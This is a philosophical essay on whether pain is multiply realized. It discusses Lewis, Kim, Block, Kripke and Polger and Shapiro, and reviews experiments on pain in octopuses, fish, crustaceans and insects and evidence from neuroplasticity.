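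Role functionalists can also argue that the higher-level property is a cause. An event has its effects because of some of its properties and not others. In Block's *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground*, a soprano's singing shatters a glass because of its volume and frequency, not because of what the words mean. One might test which property of an injured woman's condition made her groan by asking what would have happened without it. She would still have groaned if she had been in some other state that plays the pain-role, but probably not if she had been in no such state. By this test, she groaned because she was in some state that plays the role, and it made no difference that the state was N.

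Lewis could accept all of this as an explanation of the groan and still deny that the shared property is a further cause. He could add that the explanation is rather thin, because causing groans is part of the pain-role. Block's example of such a property is *dormitivity*, which a pill has if it has some other property that causes sleep. Saying that a pill put someone to sleep because it was dormitive rules out a coincidence, but doesn't explain how the pill worked. Citing pain is more informative than citing dormitivity because pain's role has many parts. Someone who learns that a woman groaned because she was in pain can also infer that she is probably injured and distressed, and that a painkiller might help. The role functionalist's property is therefore useful in explanations. Whether it is also a cause depends on whether a cause must contribute something of its own or need only make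 a difference, which is a dispute about causation in general.

### Pain and jade

A property that helps to explain individual groans might still be a poor subject for a science. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, argued that pain is a poor subject for a science if its realizers are as varied as functionalists say. Suppose that being in pain is having some property that meets a specification H, which lists pain's typical causes and effects. Suppose also that exactly three properties meet H, one each in humans, reptiles and Martians. Kim concluded that being in pain is then just having the human property, the reptilian one or the Martian one. Opponents of reduction had refused to treat this disjunction as a scientific kind because its members are so different. Kim asked why they should treat pain as a scientific kind if being in pain is just having one of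 those properties.

Block later objected that being in pain is not quite the same as having one of the three listed properties. If some fourth property had met H, a creature with it would have been in pain without having any of the three. But this doesn't remove Kim's worry, because he can list every realizer that the laws of nature allow.

Kim compared pain to jade, which may be either jadeite or nephrite. If geologists examined millions of samples of jade, found them all to be green, and then learned from their records that every sample was jadeite, they would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite. A scientific law has to be *projectible*, meaning that observed cases give some reason to expect the same of the next one. "Jade is green" fails this test because it combines two separate claims, one about jadeite and one about nephrite.

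Block illustrates what would go wrong if every disjunction were projectible. Suppose ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with arthritis. Each of them also has the property of having arthritis or lupus. If that property were projectible, these cases would support the claim that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, even if none of the patients had lupus.

Kim applied the same test to a possible law about pain, that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. If this is true of humans, it is because of how human brains are wired. Martian brains are wired differently, so experiments on humans give no reason to expect the same effect in Martians. Kim also argued more directly that pains do not form one scientific kind if their realizers have different causal powers. Scientific kinds group things by their causal powers, and each instance of pain has only the causal powers of its realizer. Kim wrote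 that psychology "remains scientific, though perhaps not a science". On this view, there can be a science of human pain and a science of reptilian pain, each reducible to the physiology of the creatures it describes, but a general science of pain would only be a list of such sciences.

Kim's argument does not account for the powers that all the realizers must share. Each realizer meets H, so it has at least the powers that H mentions, such as the power to cause distress. An investigator who knows that a Martian is in pain can safely expect those effects. The argument therefore applies only to effects outside the pain-role, and its force depends on how many of these are also shared by different kinds of creatures.

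### Fodor's defence of the special sciences

In *Special Sciences* (1974), Jerry Fodor had argued that the kinds a science uses don't need any physical unity. He gave the example of Gresham's law, the principle in economics that bad money drives out good. The law is about monetary exchanges, which may involve strings of wampum, dollar bills or signatures on cheques. Fodor accepted that each exchange is a physical event, but thought that any physical description covering all of them would be "wildly disjunctive", and that it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if they matched a single physical kind. Economists don't need such a match, because what interests them about the exchanges isn't physical. He thought the same was probably true of psychology.

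Kim turns this point against Fodor, arguing that if the physical events are so different, it is puzzling that they all obey one law. Block reports that Fodor replied in 1997 by distinguishing between closed and open disjunctions. Nothing except jadeite and nephrite could be jade, so the list of its forms is closed. The list of pain's realizers is open, because a silicon creature could feel pain even if no such creature exists. Block thought this distinction helps Kim if anything, since a property with an open-ended list of realizers seems even less likely to be projectible.

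Fodor also thought that Kim wanted an answer to an impossible question, "why is there anything except physics?" Loewer (2009) took up the question in *Why is there Anything Except Physics*. According to the conference paper *Why is there anything except physics?*, he argued that scientists can have all the explanation and confirmation they need without laws of psychology or economics that are independent of physics.

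Block's own reply to Kim relies on what he calls the Disney Principle. Teacups can think and talk in Disney films, but in the real world anything that does so needs much more structure than a teacup. The laws of nature limit how a creature that thinks or feels pain can be built, and natural selection tends to favour similar solutions to similar problems. The realizers of pain may therefore resemble one another more than Kim supposes.

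Some effects should then carry over between species and others should not. Block takes an example of the first kind from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that the probability of a creature treating a new thing like a familiar one falls roughly exponentially as the perceived difference between them grows. This holds for pigeons looking at colours and for people listening to Morse code, and Block would expect it in other evolved creatures. An example of the second kind is the pain that pilots in the unpressurized planes of the Second World War reported in teeth that dentists had worked on without a local anaesthetic. This is probably a by-product of human wiring, so there is little reason to expect anything similar in a Martian.

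Block concludes that being a kind is a matter of degree and depends on what one is trying to predict. This describes pain better than calling it a kind or denying that it is one. But scientists can't use it to predict which effects of pain will carry over from one creature to another, and Block warns against guessing from evolution alone. For example, pain might have evolved to distract creatures so that they attend to their injuries, but someone running from a bear on a sprained ankle would do better not to be distracted.

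### How Kim differs from Lewis

Kim's reductions closely resemble Lewis's restricted identities. Both philosophers identify pain in humans with a physical state that makes humans groan, and both deny that any single property does this in every creature. But Lewis keeps "pain" as an ordinary word that picks out different states in different kinds of creature. Kim holds that either pain in general is a disjunctive property or "pain" expresses a concept to which no property corresponds. On the second option, human pain and canine pain are still properties, and people are still sometimes in pain, just as there are tables although there is no science of tables.

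Lewis and Kim also treat unusual individuals differently. Lewis's kinds allow exceptions, so his madman is in pain because he is in the state that plays the pain-role in other humans. Kim's reductions rely on strict laws, each covering only creatures with a certain physical structure. If the madman's brain is different enough for the same state to make him snap his fingers, he presumably has a different structure, and the law for ordinary humans doesn't apply to him. Kim therefore has no obvious reason to say that the madman is in pain.

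### Whether "pain" is a rigid name

Kripke's view that "pain" names the same thing in every possible situation threatens all these identities, including the restricted ones. As Pelman sets it out in *Metaphysics of Pain; Semantics of 'Pain'*, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. "Pain" and "C-fibre firing" are both rigid designators.
2. So if pain is C-fibre firing, neither could possibly occur without the other.
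3. It seems possible for C-fibres to fire without anyone feeling pain.
4. Unless this appearance is misleading, pain is not C-fibre firing.

Kripke thought the same reasoning fails against the claim that heat is molecular motion. People identify heat by the sensation it gives them, so when they think they are imagining molecular motion without heat, they are really imagining it without that sensation. This explanation doesn't work for painless C-fibre firing, because people identify pain by the way it feels, and a state that doesn't feel like pain isn't pain.

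Lewis rejected the first step because he thought "pain", like "the winning number", could refer to different things in different cases. He argued against rigidity with the thought experiment in which a different state plays the pain-role and the sufferer can't tell the difference.

Pelman shows that Lewis's argument assumes that the actual state and the imagined one are different types of state even though they feel exactly the same. Kripke denies this. He holds that feeling like pain is enough to make a state pain, so both states belong to the single type that "pain" names. Lewis's argument therefore refutes only a mixture of the two views, on which "pain" is rigid but the way a state feels is not essential to it. Pelman adds that both philosophers apply "pain" to all and only the states that feel like pain, in every possible situation, so ordinary judgements about who is in pain can't show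 which of them is right.

Role functionalists can take a third option and say that "pain" is rigid and names the shared higher-level property. The sufferer has this property in both of Lewis's situations, so it is not surprising that he can't tell them apart. Role functionalists must then deny that "pain" names the state that actually plays the pain-role. Lewis thought this denial absurd, but it is what role functionalists believe.

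The dispute about names depends on what pains have in common. If they share a feeling that is essential to them, as Kripke thought, then a physical state that could occur without that feeling is not pain in humans or in anything else. If they share a functional role, the same physical state could be pain in one creature and not in another.

### What makes two pains feel alike

Block thinks that Lewis's method never addresses whether all pains share one property. The method defines a mental state by its role and then looks for the physical state that plays it. Its nickname, the Canberra Plan, gives *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground* its title. Block distinguishes two physicalist claims. The first is that nothing non-physical exists, and the second is that whenever two experiences feel alike, some physical similarity *grounds* this, meaning that they feel alike because of it. Lewis's method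 supports only the first. Block compares pain to addition. Even if souls powered some adding machines, they would be adding machines because their states worked in a way that added numbers. Similarly, Lewis's pains are pains because of their role, even if everything that plays the role is physical.

Block's main example is Commander Data, an android from *Star Trek*. Block stipulates that Data's inner states have all the causes and effects that common sense attributes to human mental states, but that he shares nothing deeper with humans, either physically or in the details of his psychology. If Data's pain feels just like a human's, a shared disjunctive property would not explain the similarity, because sharing it only means that the human has one realizer and Data has another. The common-sense role also seems too superficial to explain it. Psychologists might discover that pain makes sounds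 seem higher in pitch. Block asks why the feeling of pain should depend on the effects that ordinary people happen to know about and not on this one.

A functionalist may reply that every science defines things by what they do, but Block argues that such definitions can fail even in physics. When two neutrons meet, nothing much happens, but a neutron and an antineutron annihilate each other. A Ramsey sentence leaves out their names, so it describes both in the same way, as particles that coexist with their own type and annihilate the other. For a similar problem about positive and negative charge, Lewis suggested mentioning where each is found "hereabouts". Block accepts that this may settle what a word refers to, but being nearby is not what makes something a neutron.

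The objection is most damaging to Lewis's treatment of the madman and the Martian. They are in different physical states, and the madman's state doesn't play the pain-role in him. If their pains feel alike, Lewis can only point out that each is in the state that plays the role in others of his kind. It is hard to see how facts about others could make two experiences feel the same.

Functionalists who consider only the creature itself have a better answer. Kim pointed out in 1992 that functionalists should not expect pains to share anything intrinsic, because on their view pains share a pattern of causes and effects. This answer is consistent, but it will satisfy only people who already believe that such a pattern can determine how a state feels. According to Block, Kim had given up that belief by 2005, when he held that the felt qualities of experience have no functional definition and favoured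 dualism about them.

### Whether biology matters to the feeling

Block has since suggested that the physical realizer might itself matter to experience. His 2025 paper, summarized by SelfAwarePatterns in *Does consciousness require biology?*, is mainly about whether computers could be conscious. Block argues that theories of consciousness have neglected the possibility that consciousness requires the biological processes that carry out the brain's computations, as well as the computations themselves. He had earlier suggested which processes these might be, in a remark that Pelczar quotes in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*. Block said that the only systems people are sure are sentient process information mainly by converting electrical signals into chemical ones and back.

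Pelczar explains that for Block, biology contributes something beyond its function. Other philosophers also think biology is necessary, but only because nothing else could do the same job. If Block is right, two creatures could have states with exactly the same role, and only one of them might feel pain. Block and Fodor described a similar case in 1972, and Block's view adds that the creature without feeling might lack the necessary biology.

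In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Eric Schwitzgebel raises two difficulties for views of this kind. Their defenders usually allow that some creatures made of different materials could be conscious, so they have to explain why some differences matter and others don't. They also have to accept that consciousness might make no difference to how a mind works, although it seems to be an important psychological property. In a keynote abstract in ESPP (2026), the programme of a philosophy and psychology conference, the speaker questions Block's way of drawing the contrast, arguing that in living, conscious beings the role and the realizer are too closely connected to be rival candidates for what determines consciousness.

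Block's remark doesn't identify a property that all pains share and other states lack. Neurons also signal electrochemically during pleasure and in patients under deep anaesthesia. At most, such signalling is necessary for pain. Octopuses have neurons and would meet this requirement, but Lewis's hydraulic Martian would not, however much his injuries seemed to hurt him.

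## Whether pain really has different physical realizers

Putnam, Lewis, Kim and Block disagree about what follows if pain is one physical state in humans and another in octopuses, but they all take the possibility seriously. Putnam cited no physiological evidence of such a difference. Since the 1990s, several philosophers have argued that there is much less evidence for the difference than most of their colleagues assume.

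Anyone who claims that pain has two realizers has to show that two creatures are in the same mental state and that the physical states behind it differ in kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mark Couch pointed out in 2004 that a critic needs to defeat only one of these claims. His example was the octopus eye, which Putnam had thought almost identical in structure to a mammal's. Couch noted that octopus and primate eyes differ in their pigments, retinas and ways of focusing. But these differences also make the eyes respond to different light and at different speeds, so they don't have exactly the same function.

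The same may be true of pain. The more an octopus's brain differs from a human's, the more reason we have to doubt that the octopus feels what a human feels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Polger, who defends the identity theory, accepted this in 2004. He expected octopuses' experiences to differ from ours to the extent that their brains do, and thought that people attribute similar mental states to other species, not identical ones.

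### Coarse descriptions of pain and fine descriptions of brains

Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, argued that philosophers make multiple realization look common by describing mental states in less detail than brain states. Their example was hunger. A human and an octopus are both hungry if hunger is just a state that makes an animal look for food, but they look for different foods, in different ways and under different conditions. Philosophers ignore these differences, then treat every difference between the two brains as important. Bechtel and Mundale thought that describing both at the same level of detail would usually reveal one brain state for each mental state. They developed the argument further in a 1999 article with the same main title.

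Their argument extends to pain. On a coarse description, humans and octopuses are both in a state that injury causes and that makes them protect the wound. An equally coarse description of their nervous systems, that damage-detecting cells have set off continuing activity in the brain, could also be true of both. A finer description separates kinds of pain even within one person. When someone stubs a toe, insulated nerve fibres carry the immediate sharp pain, and slower C-fibres carry the ache that follows. In this case, a difference in the nerves goes with a difference in how the pain feels.

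Bechtel and Mundale also argued that several of neuroscientists' methods would not work so well if different brains did the same things in very different ways. In the early twentieth century, the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann mapped the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, by its types of cells and the thickness of its layers. He compared 55 species from 11 orders of mammals and gave the same number to areas that he thought corresponded. Later researchers learned much of what they know about human vision by studying macaques. Researchers who scan human brains often average results across many people, and the averages still show clear patterns.

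This is good evidence that mammals' brains have a lot in common, but we can infer little from it about octopuses. Shapiro objected that Bechtel and Mundale compared only brain structures that species had inherited from a common ancestor, where one would expect similar realizers. Averages can also hide a minority. If nine people in a study use one brain region for a task and the tenth uses another, the average will mainly show the first region. Kenneth Aizawa, a defender of multiple realization, replied that researchers can usefully compare the brains of two species even if the same mental state has a different realizer in each.

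The idea of describing minds and brains at the same level of detail is also problematic, because there is no common scale for measuring detail in both. If a one-to-one match is the only sign that two descriptions are equally detailed, it is no discovery that equally detailed descriptions match.

John Bickle looked for a common realizer at the molecular level. Fruit flies, sea slugs and mice all use the same chain of molecular reactions to turn short-term memories into lasting ones. Aizawa replied that the proteins in this chain, and the genes that code for them, differ between species. Even if Bickle is right about memory, his approach is less promising for pain. He expects such molecules to be the same across species because they have basic functions in many kinds of cell, but molecules that widespread are unlikely to be what distinguishes pain from other states.

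### When a difference makes a different realizer

A theory of multiple realization needs some way to decide which physical differences matter. Polger and Shapiro, in *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*, set out the four conditions from *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). In simpler terms, two things are different realizers of one kind if:

1. One science, or other system of classification, puts them in the same kind.
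2. Another system puts them in different kinds.
3. The features that lead the second system to separate them are among those that lead the first system to group them together.
4. The difference between them is distinct from the ordinary variation that the first system recognizes within the kind.

Polger and Shapiro apply these conditions to watches in *On Multiple Realization* (Blog of the APA, 2017). A digital watch and an analogue watch are both watches, but a jeweller repairing them would treat them as different. The mechanisms that the jeweller distinguishes are also what make each watch keep time, which satisfies condition 3. The difference is greater than one would expect between two analogue watches, which satisfies condition 4. Two analogue watches whose minute hands differ slightly in length are not different realizers, because the difference is too minor. An hourglass fails condition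 1 because it is not enough like a watch to belong to the same kind.

Lewis's two calculators store a carried seventeen in different registers, but they fail condition 3. A circuit diagram distinguishes register A from register B, but neither calculator stores seventeen because it uses one register rather than the other. A mechanical adding machine that carries digits by turning a toothed wheel would be a better example of a different realizer, because it stores the number with the wheel and its teeth. Lewis gave no general test, but these conditions support his advice not to count the two registers as two realizers.

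The conditions are much harder to apply to human and octopus pain. A general science of animal pain might group the two together, and an anatomist would certainly separate the two nervous systems. But condition 3 requires the anatomical differences to be among those that produce the pain, and nobody has identified the state that plays the pain-role in an octopus. The same mechanism might operate in two differently arranged brains, as the same kind of register operates in two places in Lewis's calculators. Condition 4 also requires the differences between the brains to do more than explain differences between the pains. If octopus pain is, for example, less precisely located than human pain, some of the differences between the brains may explain only that.

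Even Polger and Shapiro have found the conditions hard to apply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they denied in 2012 that the camera-like eyes of mammals and the compound eyes of insects were different realizers, but decided in 2016 that they were. The revised verdict seems right, but the change suggests that two careful people could also disagree about pain. Godman, in *Polger and Shapiro's The Multiple Realization Book*, suggests that if the test finds few examples in nature, this may be because Polger and Shapiro modelled it on artefacts, not because there are few examples to find.

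### Injured octopuses

Robyn Crook of San Francisco State University ran the best-known experiments on octopus pain. *Octopuses Have Affective Pain Experience* (D'Angelo 2021) describes her test of whether injury has a lasting emotional effect on octopuses or only triggers reflexes. Crook let each octopus explore a box for 15 minutes and noted which of two end chambers, with different patterns on their walls, it preferred. She later injected dilute acetic acid into one arm of each of eight octopuses and confined each animal for 20 minutes in the chamber it had preferred. When they could choose again several hours later, they avoided that chamber. Seven octopuses that received only salt water showed no such change.

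A simple reflex cannot explain this result. Crook gave the injections outside the box, so the octopuses had to associate the pattern on the walls with the state they were in while confined there.

In a second experiment, Crook injected acid and confined the octopuses in the chamber they had preferred, then injected lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and moved them to the other chamber, which they later preferred. Octopuses that had received salt water instead of acid did not come to prefer it, so lidocaine is apparently not pleasant in itself. But this is limited evidence that octopuses value relief, because they might simply have been avoiding the chamber where the acid had hurt them, as in the first experiment. To rule this out, Crook would have needed a group that received acid followed by salt water.

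The octopuses injected with acid also groomed the wound with their beaks for the full 20 minutes and stripped off a small area of skin. They stopped when Crook gave them lidocaine. Finally, she recorded from the nerves that connect the arms to the brain. The acid set off activity that lasted more than half an hour, and lidocaine quickly stopped it. She made these recordings in tissue from dead animals, so they show that the arm sends information about the injury towards the brain, but not what the brain does with it.

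Related species behave in similar ways. *Impact of Lidocaine on Pain-Related Grooming in Cuttlefish* reports that cuttlefish groomed an arm injected with acid, groomed more often after a stronger dose, and groomed much less when given lidocaine. Mather (2022), in *The Case for Octopus Consciousness*, describes an experiment in which slightly injured squid noticed and fled an approaching sea bass sooner than uninjured squid did. Injured squid given an anaesthetic lost this wariness, and the fish caught more of them. However, the squid paid no visible attention to their wounds, so injury can have some of pain's usual effects without others.

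The easiest question is *whether an octopus's state plays the pain-role*. In the earlier table of ten platitudes, the two unknowns were distress and a wish for the state to stop. Crook's first experiment is good evidence of something like distress, and her second is weaker evidence of such a wish. If both are present, the octopus reaches the lower of the table's two thresholds.

Whether the octopus is in pain depends partly on one's theory. A functionalist who accepts the lower threshold can conclude that it is. Someone who thinks, like Block, that a state could play pain's role without feeling like anything will want further evidence. The pain researcher Jeffrey Mogil, who was not involved in Crook's study, told D'Angelo that "there's just no way to argue with any of this". Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues are more cautious. In *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (2026),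 they point out that avoidance can come from fear, learning or reflexes as well as from pain, and that similar behaviour alone doesn't establish similar experience.

The review *Animal welfare risks from commercial practices involving cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans* explains that the UK Parliament recognized octopuses, crabs and their relatives as sentient in 2022, after researchers had assessed more than 300 studies. It adds that scientists still disagree about how to interpret the evidence. A legislature may reasonably protect animals that might feel pain, but these animals can be counterexamples to the identity theory only if they actually feel it.

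The question with the least direct evidence is whether the octopus has a different kind of realizer. Crook told D'Angelo that octopuses and humans have evolved separately for at least 500 million years, and octopuses process much of their sensory information in their arms. It would be surprising if the two brains produced pain in the same way. But this is an inference from anatomy and evolution, as Putnam's was, and nobody has directly compared the two pain states.

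*Designing Brains for Pain* uses multiple realization to argue against octopus pain. Octopuses still swim away from harmful stimuli after surgeons remove the inferior frontal system, part of the brain. They can also still learn from electric shocks to avoid things they see, which depends on other parts of the brain. The paper concludes that if octopuses feel pain in all these cases, several regions of one brain must each produce it independently, and that this is unlikely.

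This conclusion doesn't follow from the surgery alone. People pull their hands away from a hot stove by a reflex in the spinal cord, so an escape response that survives the surgery may not involve pain. A single pain-state elsewhere in the brain could also affect several separate systems for learning. But if the paper is right that pain would have to arise independently in each region, octopuses would be an actual example of the variation within one individual that Horgan considered possible.

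### Fish, crustaceans and insects

*Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas* recounts a similar experiment on fish, in which researchers injected the lips of trout with acetic acid or salt water. Only the trout that received acid rubbed their lips on the bottom of the tank and rocked abnormally. Morphine reduced both behaviours. The state that the acid causes in trout therefore has some of the outward effects in the pain-role, though this experiment provides less evidence about distress than Crook's work on octopuses does.

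Those who doubt that fish feel pain argue that human pain depends on the neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain, which fish don't have. This argument assumes that any pain must have the same realizer as human pain, which Putnam denied. He could accept that human pain is a state of the neocortex and conclude that trout have a different realizer. It is also possible that the human pain-state occurs in older parts of the brain that humans share with fish. Trout could then be in pain and have the same realizer as humans.

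The behaviour of trout cannot settle which of these is right. Researchers would have to find out which parts of the human brain are essential to pain, and not merely active during it. Whether two species have different realizers also depends on the level at which we describe their brains. Sinmez and colleagues compare birds with mammals because both have circuits that may support emotion, although birds' forebrains lack the layers of the neocortex. Bird pain and human pain have different realizers if the layers themselves matter to the feeling, but they may have the same one if only the pattern of connections matters.

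Crustaceans have very different nervous systems from humans. In an early experiment, researchers brushed one antenna of glass prawns with acetic acid or caustic soda. The prawns groomed that antenna and rubbed it against the tank, but did so less if the researchers had first treated the antenna with a local anaesthetic. Signals from the antenna therefore probably caused the behaviour, but the anaesthetic would have blocked those signals whether or not they led to any feeling.

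More recent work on crustaceans therefore looks for effects that go beyond a reflex. *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, a 2025 review, examines experiments on whether harmful stimuli change how crustaceans use shelters. A reflex can pull an animal away from danger without any decision by the brain. But an animal that gives up a shelter more readily when the shelter is less valuable seems to weigh the harm against its need for shelter. Putnam's account of pain requires this kind of weighing, so these experiments test for the pain-role better than grooming does.

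But even a convincing trade-off would not settle whether crustaceans feel pain. Another review from 2025, *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, warns that it is circular to call a stimulus "painful" and then use the animal's response as evidence of pain. It also describes a 1984 review that considered pain highly unlikely in all invertebrates except perhaps octopuses and their relatives.

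Whether insects feel pain is even less settled. *Towards Bioethical and Functional Standards in the Slaughter Methods of Edible Insects*, a 2026 review, considers ethical approaches that don't require direct evidence that they do. Insect memory provides a better case for multiple realization. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that humans rely on the hippocampus for memory, while bees rely on very different structures called mushroom bodies, and concludes that memory is probably multiply realizable. But as with hunger, this would count only against the view that *every* mental state is a brain state.

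The more distantly an animal is related to humans, the more likely it is that any pain it feels has a different realizer, but the less certain it is that the animal feels pain at all. This makes it hard for defenders of multiple realization to find a clear example. Chimpanzees almost certainly feel pain, but its realizer is probably much the same as in humans. Insect brains almost certainly differ from human brains, but insects may feel nothing. Octopuses are the best example so far because there is fairly good evidence both that they feel pain and that its realizer is different. The evidence makes it probable that pain is multiply realized, but does not establish it.

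### Variation among humans

Lewis's restricted identities, which equate pain with a physical state only within a kind, would still hold if pain had different physical realizers in humans and octopuses. But if the realizers varied enough among humans, a kind could contain only one person. In 1994, Lewis thought the amount of human variation depends on how far people are "hard-wired" and how much their wiring differs.

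Brains can reorganize themselves after an injury. In monkeys that have lost the nerve supply from part of a hand, the brain cells that used to respond to that part may start responding to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Polger and Shapiro don't count this as multiple realization, because the cells have changed their function. Multiple realization would require different cells or mechanisms to perform the same function.

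In a more dramatic example, researchers redirected nerves from the eyes of developing ferrets so that the signals reached the auditory cortex, which normally processes sound. The ferrets could still see, but much less well than other ferrets. Their auditory cortex developed some of the distinctive anatomy of a normal visual cortex. Their poorer vision therefore seems to depend on a mechanism partly similar to the normal one, but in an unusual place. This is closer to a calculator that uses a different register than to one that stores numbers on a toothed wheel.

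Philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from such cases. Maimon and Hemmo argue in *Does Neuroplasticity Support the Hypothesis of Multiple Realizability?* that reorganization relies on mechanisms that already exist in the brain, and that this supports the identity theory. But one mechanism can produce different results, just as one factory can make both clockwork and electric robots, so the question is whether the reorganized brain works in the same way as before. Richardson (2009) argues in *Multiple realization and methodological pluralism* that the recovery of language after brain damage substantially supports multiple realization, provided that patients keep the same cognitive functions. Kim and Bickle doubt that patients usually do, because they often perform worse after recovering than they did before the damage.

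Healthy brains also vary. Carrie Figdor points out that scans often show activity in different areas when different people perform the same task, or even when one person repeats it. She uses the biological term *degeneracy* for the ability of different structures to perform the same function, and argues that neuroscientists already treat it as a serious hypothesis about the brain. This is a good reply to Bechtel and Mundale's claim that neuroscientists implicitly reject multiple realization. But her argument doesn't show how often degeneracy occurs, and different areas might still work in the same way.

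Aizawa suggested looking at functions that the body has to keep constant as it changes. For example, the reflex that moves people's eyes to keep their vision steady when they turn their heads has to adapt as a child's head grows. In comments on their post, Polger and Shapiro replied that nobody has thought this kind of variation prevents scientists from reducing a function to its physical basis. Aizawa has a point, however, if the question is whether different physical arrangements can do the same job. Their disagreement is partly about what "multiple realization" should mean.

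All of these examples concern vision, touch, language or reflexes, so applying them to pain takes a further step. People differ in how much a given injury hurts, but differences in the amount of pain don't require different kinds of realizer. Asymbolia doesn't support multiple realization either, because the patient's state has also lost much of pain's functional role.

On this evidence, Lewis does not need to treat each person as a separate kind. He can describe the human pain-state in a way that allows its exact location to vary, as he did with the two registers. But the description must still specify a mechanism, as "the state of whichever register the switch has selected" does, and not just a role, as in "whatever state stores the carried number". If people's pains turned out to share nothing more specific than their role, Lewis could not make them one physical state by describing them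 more abstractly. He would have to divide humans into several kinds, though each person would be a separate kind only if no two people shared a mechanism.

### Merely possible realizers

Some defenders of multiple realization think that evidence about octopuses and ferrets is irrelevant. Polger and Shapiro quote Richard Fumerton, who wrote in 2007 that nobody needs research to see that creatures with very different brains *could* have the same mental states as humans, and that watching enough *Star Trek* should be sufficient. If an identity theorist claims that pain is *necessarily* N, the claim is false if a creature could feel pain without being in N, even if no such creature exists. Putnam used similar reasoning when he appealed to imaginary X-worlders to argue against the claim that pain entails behaviour.

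Polger and Shapiro, in *Evidence and Modality*, reply that claims about what is possible need evidence too. They think the best evidence that pain could have other realizers would be that it actually has them. They argue that if there are no actual cases, it should be harder to show that such cases are possible. Umut Baysan objects that philosophers interested in possible realizers will find this disappointing.

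Polger and Shapiro are right that a story about a Martian cannot settle the matter by itself. A writer can describe a Martian who screams, limps and asks for painkillers, but the identity theorist will say this shows only that a creature could *act* as if it were in pain. If the writer adds that the Martian really feels pain, he assumes what the story was supposed to prove. Polger argued similarly in 2004 that the stronger claims about multiple realization are plausible only to people who already accept functionalism. Still, if most people readily accept that the Martian is in pain, this is some evidence about what they mean by "pain". An identity theorist who denies that the Martian is in pain has to explain why they are wrong.

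Lewis doesn't have to deny this, because he never claimed that pain is necessarily N. His identity claims are only about what is actually true, so a possible human whose pain is not N is not a counterexample.

Possible realizers still matter to Lewis, because he argued that if different states could play the same role under the same laws of nature, creatures with those different states could exist together in one world. This gave him a reason to restrict his identities to kinds of creature even before anyone had found two realizers in the actual world. If every creature in pain turned out to be in the same physical state, the restrictions would be unnecessary, but the identities would still be true. The discovery would be a much more serious problem for Putnam, whose case against the identity theory depends on its being unlikely that all creatures in pain share a physical state.
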